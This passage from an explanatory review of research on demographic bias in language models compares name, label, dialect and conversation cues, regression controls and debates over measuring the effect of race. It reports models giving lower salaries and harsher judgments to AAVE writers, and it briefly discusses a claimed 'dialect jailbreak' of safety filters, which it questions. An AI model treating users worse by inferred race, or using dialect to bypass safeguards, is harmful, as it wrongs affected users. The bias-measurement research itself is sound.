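| Legal, Llama | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.990 to 1.032 |
| Legal, OLMo-2 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 1.003 to 1.046 |
| Salary, GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.999 to 1.007 |
| Salary, Llama | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.976 to 1.007 |
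| Salary, OLMo-2 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

They counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. They found reversals in eight of the nine task-model pairs for race and eight of the nine for gender. The exceptions were OLMo-2's health answers for race and its legal answers for gender.

The rule can count a reversal even when a gap is small or not clearly different from zero. Llama's legal answers count as a racial reversal although their highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so the disagreement is really between a gap and no gap. The ratios fall at least 1% above and below 1 in only three of the racial reversals and two of the gender ones. GPT-5.2's legal answers are the clearest case. Under one cue, Black users were about 4% less likely than White users to be told that the law was on their side, and under another they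 were about 2% more likely.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how often testing with a single cue would give an unusual result. The result for each cue could favour one group, favour the other or show no difference, and they compared it with the most common result among the seven or eight cues. The two differed in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

These figures include cues that showed no gap where most others showed one, so they overstate how often a tester would get the direction backwards. The reference is also unreliable. In two of the nine racial comparisons, only three of the eight cues agreed with it. Three of the cues are name lists that usually agree with each other, so names influence the reference more than dialect does. This may partly explain why names rarely disagreed with the reference, while dialect disagreed with it in six of the nine racial comparisons.

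The gender results cover only users whom the cues presented as Black or White, so they may not hold for other groups.

### How clearly each cue signals race

One possible reason for the disagreements is that some cues barely signal race. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. In the instructions, they encouraged guessing and told the models that most of the prompts contained demographic cues. The table shows how often each model classified the user as Black when the cue was meant to signal that.

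| Cue | Llama | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names, Rosenman | 11.2% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Names, Tzioumis | 4.7% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Names, Elder and Hayes | 4.7% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Conversations, PRISM | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.23% |
| Conversations, Community Alignment | 0.13% | 0.0% | 0.20% |

The names were much less reliable cues for race here than in *AgentFairBench*, where the models saw each name alone and always recognised the intended race. Here the name came with a question about something else, and the lists included less obvious names such as Byron and Wanda.

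As with names matched on class, a weak signal of race shrinks the gap a test can find. Llama inferred that the user was Black for about 11% of prompts with Black names from the Rosenman list and, judging by its error rate, for about 2% of those with White names. If it recommended $2,000 less for every user it inferred to be Black, the average gap between the lists would be about $180.

Strong cues can hide differences between models. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested models on résumés without names. Every model identified the applicant's ethnic or cultural group from the strongest cues, but with the weakest cues, their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

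### Reading level

A cue also changes the text in ways unrelated to race. Tonneau and colleagues measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Questions without a cue had an average grade level of 6.1. Names raised the average by 1.1 to 1.3 grades, stated labels by 1.6, and conversation histories by 4.5 to 5.1. Dialect lowered it by 0.7. The histories also made the prompts four to seven times as long and much more positive in tone, since they contain a chatbot's polite replies.

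These differences in reading level can help explain why average answers vary between kinds of cue. They can confound a racial gap only if the Black and White versions of the same cue differ in reading level. Names and labels add nearly the same text for both groups, so reading level should have little effect on the gaps measured with them.

The dialect test differs from the others because its White version has no cue. It compares a question in AAVE with the original in standard English, so race, grammar, formality and reading level all change together. Tonneau and colleagues chose this reference because a White dialect, such as a Southern one, would also signal region or class. Llama and OLMo-2 classified nearly all users without a cue as White, which supports the choice for those two models. GPT-5.2 usually classified them as unknown, so its dialect gap is the difference between users who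 write in AAVE and users of no particular race.

### Signalled race, inferred race and reading level

To separate these influences, Tonneau and colleagues ran a regression for each model and task:

answer = question + a × inferred race + b × signalled race + c × reading grade + remainder

Because the regression includes a term for the question, it compares answers to the same question under different cues. The table's first two columns compare Black with White users, and the third gives the effect of one extra grade. Health and legal results are in percentage points.

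| Model and task | Inferred race | Signalled race | One extra grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama, legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama, salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo-2, health | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-2, legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-2, salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2, health | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
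| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine regressions, and inferred race was in seven. In those seven, inferred race had a larger effect than signalled race, which suggests that the models respond more to the race they infer than to the race the tester meant to signal.

The result makes sense, but the regression does not establish it. Tonneau and colleagues chose which race each prompt signalled, but not which race the model inferred. The inferred race depended heavily on the kind of cue, and the regression has no term for that. Going by Llama's accuracy figures, conversation histories make up only about 6% of the prompts it classified as coming from Black users, compared with 39% of all prompts. The estimate for inferred race therefore partly reflects differences between conversations and the names and labels, and conversations change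 the answers for reasons other than inferred race.

The estimates change as we would expect given this problem. Adding reading level, which partly separates conversations from the other cues, cut the inferred-race estimate from 9.4 to 4.2 points for Llama's legal answers and raised it from −1.7 to +4.8 points for OLMo-2's.

Tonneau and colleagues also checked the result by adding variables for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness. Without these variables, the check gave estimates similar to those from the original regressions, but only three of the nine inferred-race effects were significant, so its margins of error were evidently wider. With the variables added, four were significant.

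A separate regression on the dialect prompts alone estimated that Llama gave salaries $11,057 lower for users it inferred to be Black. That regression doesn't control for which question was asked, so it compares salaries for different jobs and cities and is weak evidence about race.

### OLMo-2 and dialect

OLMo-2 never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than either other model's did. Compared with the standard English versions, questions in AAVE received about 8% more "yes" answers on health, 4% more on legal matters and 8% lower salary recommendations. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that a cue's wording can change a model's answers without the model inferring race.

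That is plausible, but OLMo-2's classifications are a poor guide to what it infers. Even when the prompt stated that the user was Black, it classified the user as Black only 65.1% of the time, and it never did so for any of the names. It may pick up racial information that its classifications do not show. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' outputs with their internal activity and concluded that tests of outputs underestimate the models' internal demographic associations.

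If wording is the cause, reading level explains very little of the pay cut. OLMo-2's salaries fell by about $400 for each grade easier the question was, and the AAVE questions were 0.65 of a grade easier. That accounts for a drop of about $260, while an 8% cut to a $100,000 salary is $8,000. Something else about the dialect must explain the rest, such as its grammar, its informality or spellings like "bruizin'". A tester could learn more by giving OLMo-2 informal or misspelled questions that do not suggest any racial group.

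### Dialect against a stated profile

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared dialect with a stated profile in a different task. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The stated profile described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. The dialect versions instead gave the instruction in AAVE or Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and left the sentence opening in standard English.

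Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the sentence.

| Group | Stated profile | Dialect or control |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (AAVE) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singlish) |

Haq and Saldías describe the low rates on the right as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect bypasses safety filters that a stated identity would trigger. But the rate for the standard English control was slightly lower than the AAVE rate. The table fits a simpler explanation, that the stated profile raised refusals and AAVE did little to change them.

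Besides giving the user's race, the profile described the user as a sales executive who needed help, while the control had no such text. This could be why even White users had a rate 16 points higher with a profile than without one. A version with the job and the request for help but no race would show how much of the increase came from race and how much from the other text.

The comparison between stated profiles is much cleaner, because the prompts differ by a single word. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 8.2 points more often for users labeled Black than for users labeled White. The gap between AAVE and standard English was 0.9 points, which could be chance. A tester would therefore report a substantial racial gap using labels but almost none using dialect.

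Only 38 of these 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt. That is a reasonable response to half a sentence, but it does not explain why Black users received it more often. Outright refusals, however, were more common for the White profile, with 15, than for the Black profile, with seven.

Each dialect also had only one wording. The AAVE instruction included the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is garbled in any dialect. As with five conversations per group, collecting thousands of answers does not test whether another AAVE sentence would have had the same effect.

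### The earlier finding of hidden prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made the contrast between dialect and labels well known in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 models that are now old, the newest being GPT-4. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

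They used 2,019 tweets in AAVE with standard English translations. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". After each tweet, the model had to complete a sentence about the person who wrote it, and the researchers measured the probability of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For each word x, the score is

score(x) = average of log [P(x after the AAVE tweet) / P(x after its translation)]

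A positive score means that the model associates the word more with the AAVE version.

The models' associations with AAVE were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that surveys of people have recorded since 1933. When the prompt instead stated that someone was Black, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, including "brilliant" and "intelligent", so a test that used only labels would have missed this bias. In invented murder trials where the only other information was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAVE and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

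Labels sometimes produce more bias than indirect cues. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the text was in dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of an urban youth language, also found stronger stereotypes when the prompt named the language and the ethnic groups. These labels describe how someone speaks, and models may have had less training to be careful about speech than about race.

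Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version in which the AAVE and standard English tweets were unrelated. This is closer to real use, where people who write differently often discuss different things, but it reintroduces topic as a confounder. According to their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the two versions gave similar scores for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with a correlation of 0.83 for each. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was only 0.19, so the content of the tweets probably mattered a lot.

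### Race, prestige or difficulty

Even when the meaning is held fixed, AAVE differs from standard English in prestige as well as in the race it suggests. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate prestige from race by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety taught and used in institutions, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin. Both suggest a Nigerian speaker, so a difference in how a model treats them cannot come from nationality or race alone.

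Across ten models, Pidgin and AAVE raised the probability of negative words about a tenant, neighbour or roommate compared with standard American English, while Nigerian Standard English lowered it. This suggests that prestige or formality matters separately from race, although a language model wrote the Nigerian versions and may have exaggerated their differences. The effects were small. Changing the colour someone liked from red to blue shifted the probabilities almost as much.

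Another possibility is that models attach negative words to text that is hard for them to process. Abdullah and Orji measured this difficulty with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Perplexity averaged 243 for AAVE, 195 for Pidgin, 71 for standard American English and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. Its correlation with negative associations was 0.92, but this was calculated from only four points, one for each variety.

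Hofmann and colleagues' results count against difficulty predicting AAVE as the whole explanation. The larger models they tested predicted AAVE better than the smaller ones, yet had stronger negative associations with it. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not account for the stereotypes.

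## What a claim about one attribute can mean

Tonneau and colleagues found that testers can reach opposite conclusions about how a model treats Black users depending on whether they signal race through names, labels, conversations or dialect. A tester has to define the effect of race before deciding which cue comes closest to measuring it. Some researchers want to isolate race from everything associated with it. Others think this removes much of what race is, and still others would report only the effect of each cue.

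### Isolating the attribute

The economist James Heckman defined discrimination as the effect of varying race while keeping everything else constant. On this definition, any other signal in a name or conversation contaminates the measurement, so testers balance groups or hold attributes fixed to remove it. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) quotes the economist Roland Fryer, who called the effect of race the "holy grail" that researchers keep trying to estimate but never quite do.

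A person's race fits this definition badly. Experimenters cannot assign it, and many things they might hold constant, such as schooling or income, may result from it. Holding a result of race constant removes part of the effect, an error called post-treatment bias. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid both problems by studying perceived race. In their example of death penalty decisions, the effect begins when the decision-maker perceives the defendant's race, so a researcher can hold constant whatever happened earlier, such as the defendant's schooling.

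This approach suits language models even better than people, because a tester can give a model the same prompt twice with only one word changed. It is also useful in practice, because a developer who finds a racial gap needs to know whether the model is reacting to race or to signs of poverty in order to choose the right remedy.

When a test changes one attribute and holds everything else constant, it is hard to decide what "everything else" includes. A reader who sees the name Lakisha may picture a Black woman from a poor neighbourhood. The tester has to decide whether the neighbourhood is a confound or part of what the reader perceives as race.

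### Race as a bundle of elements

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. A summary quoted in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) includes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status in these elements. Sen and Wasow describe two kinds of study that can support causal claims. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, as a name audit does. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

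A tester could make the second kind of comparison with DaQuan and Jabari, names that Gaddis matched on race but not on mothers' education. If a model classified both names as Black but gave different answers for them, class would be a likely reason.

If class is part of race, a test that removes class also removes part of what the tester set out to study. Crabtree and colleagues write that some scholars may see the class signal in names as a "feature, not a bug". An employer who rejects Black applicants because he or she assumes they are poor is still discriminating by race, and an audit with class-matched names could miss it. Crabtree and colleagues suggest crossing racial cues with class cues, which would show how much of the racial gap depends on class.

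In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2014) welcomed Sen and Wasow's approach but thought that such studies might change only the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself or its elements. This concern matters a great deal for research on how race shapes a person's life, but less for an audit of a language model, which is meant to measure how the model responds to a cue.

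### Kohler-Hausmann's critique

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that there is no effect of race alone to measure. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop worker gives him a free newspaper. An audit likewise changes only a person's apparent race. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, this does not isolate race, because race affects what everything else about a person means to others.

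For example, a researcher might list a high school diploma on the résumés of a Black and a White applicant. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse. The researcher could instead give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly White school, but the employer might then make other assumptions. Neither version presents two applicants who differ only in race.

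Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give a similar example about arrests. A prosecutor reads that a Black person and a White person were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the White person's presence there surprising and the Black person's unremarkable, so matching the two cases on location can make them differ in how unusual the location seems.

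Names raise the same problem. In the survey by Crabtree and colleagues, stating a degree did not equalise perceived class. To equalise it, a tester would have to give the Black applicant a more prestigious degree, so the qualifications would no longer match.

Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable. They are evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the credentials in the study deserve the same treatment. Matching the credentials does not remove the need for this moral judgement. For example, if a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people may disagree about whether this is sex discrimination.

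Tests of language models involve such judgements too. Tonneau and colleagues wanted their salary questions to include every legitimate factor in pay, so they had to decide which factors were legitimate. They included the user's city, and so treated it as fair for the same job to pay less in one place than in another.

This critique is persuasive about the need for judgement, but separating the elements is still useful. One model might recommend less to any user who seems poor, while another might recommend less to Black users whether they seem rich or poor. A test that varies race and class together cannot distinguish these models.

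Some models may also link race and class more closely than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers can test what a perception of race includes. In *AgentFairBench*, Qwen identified the race of every name but never rated a Black-coded name as lower status. If these ratings reflect what Qwen infers, a test could remove the class signal and lose little of what Qwen associates with race.

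The economist Evan Rose (2022) also starts from the premise that race is a social category, but tries to keep measurement possible. Rose advises researchers to measure how much a cue changes the decision-maker's perception of someone's identity, instead of relying on the race recorded in the data. Tonneau and colleagues did a rough version of this when they asked models to classify the user's race.

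### Reporting only the effect of the cue

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that apparent effects of race or gender are better understood as responses to specific cues. They recommend testing several cues that people really use, and reporting the result for each cue and the range across them instead of one pooled figure. They also recommend checking how strongly each cue signals the group, how it changes the language, and which other attributes it may convey.

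The advantage is that testers claim only what they have measured. A tester who replaces Emily with Greg can report the effect of the swap without a theory of gender. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends similar caution, arguing that the conditions for inferring a cause often fail for race, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause.

However, a regulator usually wants to know whether Black users get worse advice, and separate results for eight cues do not show this. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the overall disparity depends on how often each group uses each cue.

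In an invented example, a model recommends $1,000 less after a message in AAVE and $2,000 more after a user says they are Black. If 10% of Black users write in AAVE, another 1% state their race and no White user does either, the model recommends $80 less to Black users on average (0.10 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $2,000). Stating one's race has the larger effect per user, but the overall gap follows the dialect effect because more users write in AAVE. A tester therefore needs usage data as well as test results to estimate the overall gap. Eloundou and colleagues report one example of usage data, the share of chats in which ChatGPT had the user's name.

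### Names as stand-ins for identity

Gautam and colleagues question whether researchers should use names at all to decide which group a person belongs to. They cite a study that compared name-based classification tools with self-reported data from nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The tools misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese, or Korean.

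These errors also do harm, because inferring gender from names often misgenders trans people and leaves out non-binary people. Gautam and colleagues conclude that an inclusive analysis is possible only if researchers stop using names to infer individuals' gender or race.

A name audit can avoid much of this problem because it only needs the model to associate the name with a group. It does not need to classify any real person. Gautam and colleagues accept that some names may be more valid as signals of how others perceive someone than of that person's identity.

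Their objection still applies when a tester generalises from names to users. Many Black users have names that a model does not associate with Black people, so a result for the names Lakisha and Jamal may not show how the model treats those users. If the tester excludes ambiguous names, the test does not cover the people who have them.

The associations of names also vary by country. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, where Kevin suggests a lower social class. As a sensible precaution, Weeber and colleagues renamed their non-binary name profile "unisex".

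### Total and direct effects through topic

A tester also has to decide how to treat the topic of conversation. In the PRISM conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, for example, younger users discussed job searches more often. A tester may want to know whether the model reacts to age or whether younger users fare worse, and these questions can have different answers.

In an invented example, a model recommends $98,000 after a conversation about a job search and $100,000 after any other conversation. Job searches come up in 30% of younger users' conversations and 10% of older users'.

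| | Job search | Other topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | $98,000 | $100,000 | $99,400 |
| Older users | $98,000 | $100,000 | $99,800 |
| Gap | $0 | $0 | −$400 |

The gap within each topic is the direct effect of age, the part that does not come through topic. It is zero here because the model does not react to age. The −$400 gap between the averages is the total effect, which also includes the part that comes through topic. Younger users do fare worse on average, so both answers are correct.

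The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the model also adds $200 for younger users whatever the topic. The direct effect is then +$200, but younger users average $99,600 and older users still average $99,800, so the total effect is −$200. A study would report an advantage for younger users if it controlled for topic and a disadvantage if it did not.

A model can be unfair even when the direct effect is zero. An earlier chat about a job search is a poor reason to recommend a lower salary for the same job. If the developer removed the $2,000 penalty for that chat, the $400 gap in the table would disappear, even though the model never reacted to age.

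The total effect also depends on how often people discuss each topic. If job searches came up in only 12% of younger users' conversations, the gap in the table would shrink from $400 to $40. Many PRISM conversations had an assigned subject, so a total effect measured with PRISM may differ from the total in everyday use.

A gap that remains after controlling for topic may come from writing style or the chatbot's earlier replies, so it does not prove that the model reacts to age. Controlling for topic can also create a gap. Suppose people discuss job searches only if they are young or out of work, and people who are out of work write in a way that lowers the model's recommendation. Every older user in the job-search group is then out of work, but many of the younger ones are not. These younger users will receive higher recommendations on average, even if the model has no information about age.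 Assigning topics at random prevents this, because employment then does not affect who discusses what.

### Which controls to include in a regression

The same reasoning applies to other controls. Kearney and colleagues dropped any control that had an "established real-world relationship" with the attribute they were studying. This makes sense if the control is a consequence of the attribute and the researchers want the total effect, because controlling for it would remove part of that effect.

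But a real-world link can also run the other way. Kearney and colleagues left age out of their education regression. Age affects how much education people have had time to complete, but education does not affect age. Age can therefore confound the effect of education, so researchers estimating that effect should control for age.

Suppose a model recommends $1,000 less to users under 35 than to older users, whatever their education. If 60% of users without a degree are under 35, compared with 40% of graduates, the model will recommend $200 more to graduates on average. In a regression without age, that $200 would appear as an effect of education. The figure would still correctly describe the average difference between graduates and non-graduates in that sample.

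The birth-region regression leaves out ethnicity, so it describes the combined difference between people from different regions, which is reasonable to report. But the ethnicity regression leaves out birth region, so a gap for Black users and a gap for users born in Africa may be largely the same gap. Readers should not count them as two separate findings.

Adding controls can also mislead. Kohler-Hausmann mentions a warning about "included variable bias" by Ian Ayres and Jonathan Borowsky, who objected in a study of policing to controlling for individual officers' characteristics because they did not accept those characteristics as a legitimate explanation for racial disparities. When it is unclear whether a control belongs in a regression, researchers can report the gap with and without it and explain what each figure means.

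### Wording claims to match the design

The table gives example sentences for four designs, based on results from earlier sections. The claims in the last column may be true, but the test does not establish them.

| Design | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "The four models recommended $5,820 more on average with male names and pronouns than with female ones." | "The models recommend less to women because of their gender." |
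| Stated labels | "The models advised seeking medical care 8.9 percentage points more often when the user's message stated that the user was Black than when it stated that the user was White." | "In ordinary chats, the models advise Black users to seek care more often." |
| Balanced conversations | "The models recommended $666 less after five conversations by users aged 55 or over than after five by users aged 35 to 54, matched on gender and ethnicity." | "The models recommend less to older users." |
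| Unbalanced conversations | "Llama 3 recommended slightly more after PRISM conversations by women than after those by men, adjusting for age, ethnicity and conversation type." | "Llama 3 infers that a user is a woman and recommends more." |

A tester who runs a name test can attribute the gap to the names, or to the names and pronouns if both changed. To attribute it to gender alone, the tester needs evidence that nothing else the names suggest explains the gap. Born and colleagues obtained such evidence by stating gender and age outright.

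When a prompt states the user's attribute as a label, the tester can report the effect of stating that attribute. That effect includes the influence of anything else the model associates with the label, such as income. If the test crosses the label with stated age and gender, the tester can add "at the same stated age and gender" to the claim. A claim about ordinary chats would need evidence from tests that use the cues people normally give.

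If conversations are balanced on gender and ethnicity, differences in the mix of those two attributes can't explain a gap between groups. The groups may still differ in content and social class, and five conversations per group support a claim only about those conversations. A larger sample would support a claim about similar users, and matching on topic would support the further claim that topic does not explain the gap.

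Unbalanced conversations can show how the advice differed between groups in the sample, and the tester should state which variables, if any, they controlled for. If the people and questions in the sample resemble a chatbot's real users and their questions, the unadjusted gap estimates how differently the groups fare in practice. To say that the model reacted to gender, the tester would also need evidence that the model inferred gender from the conversations and that this inference changed its answers.
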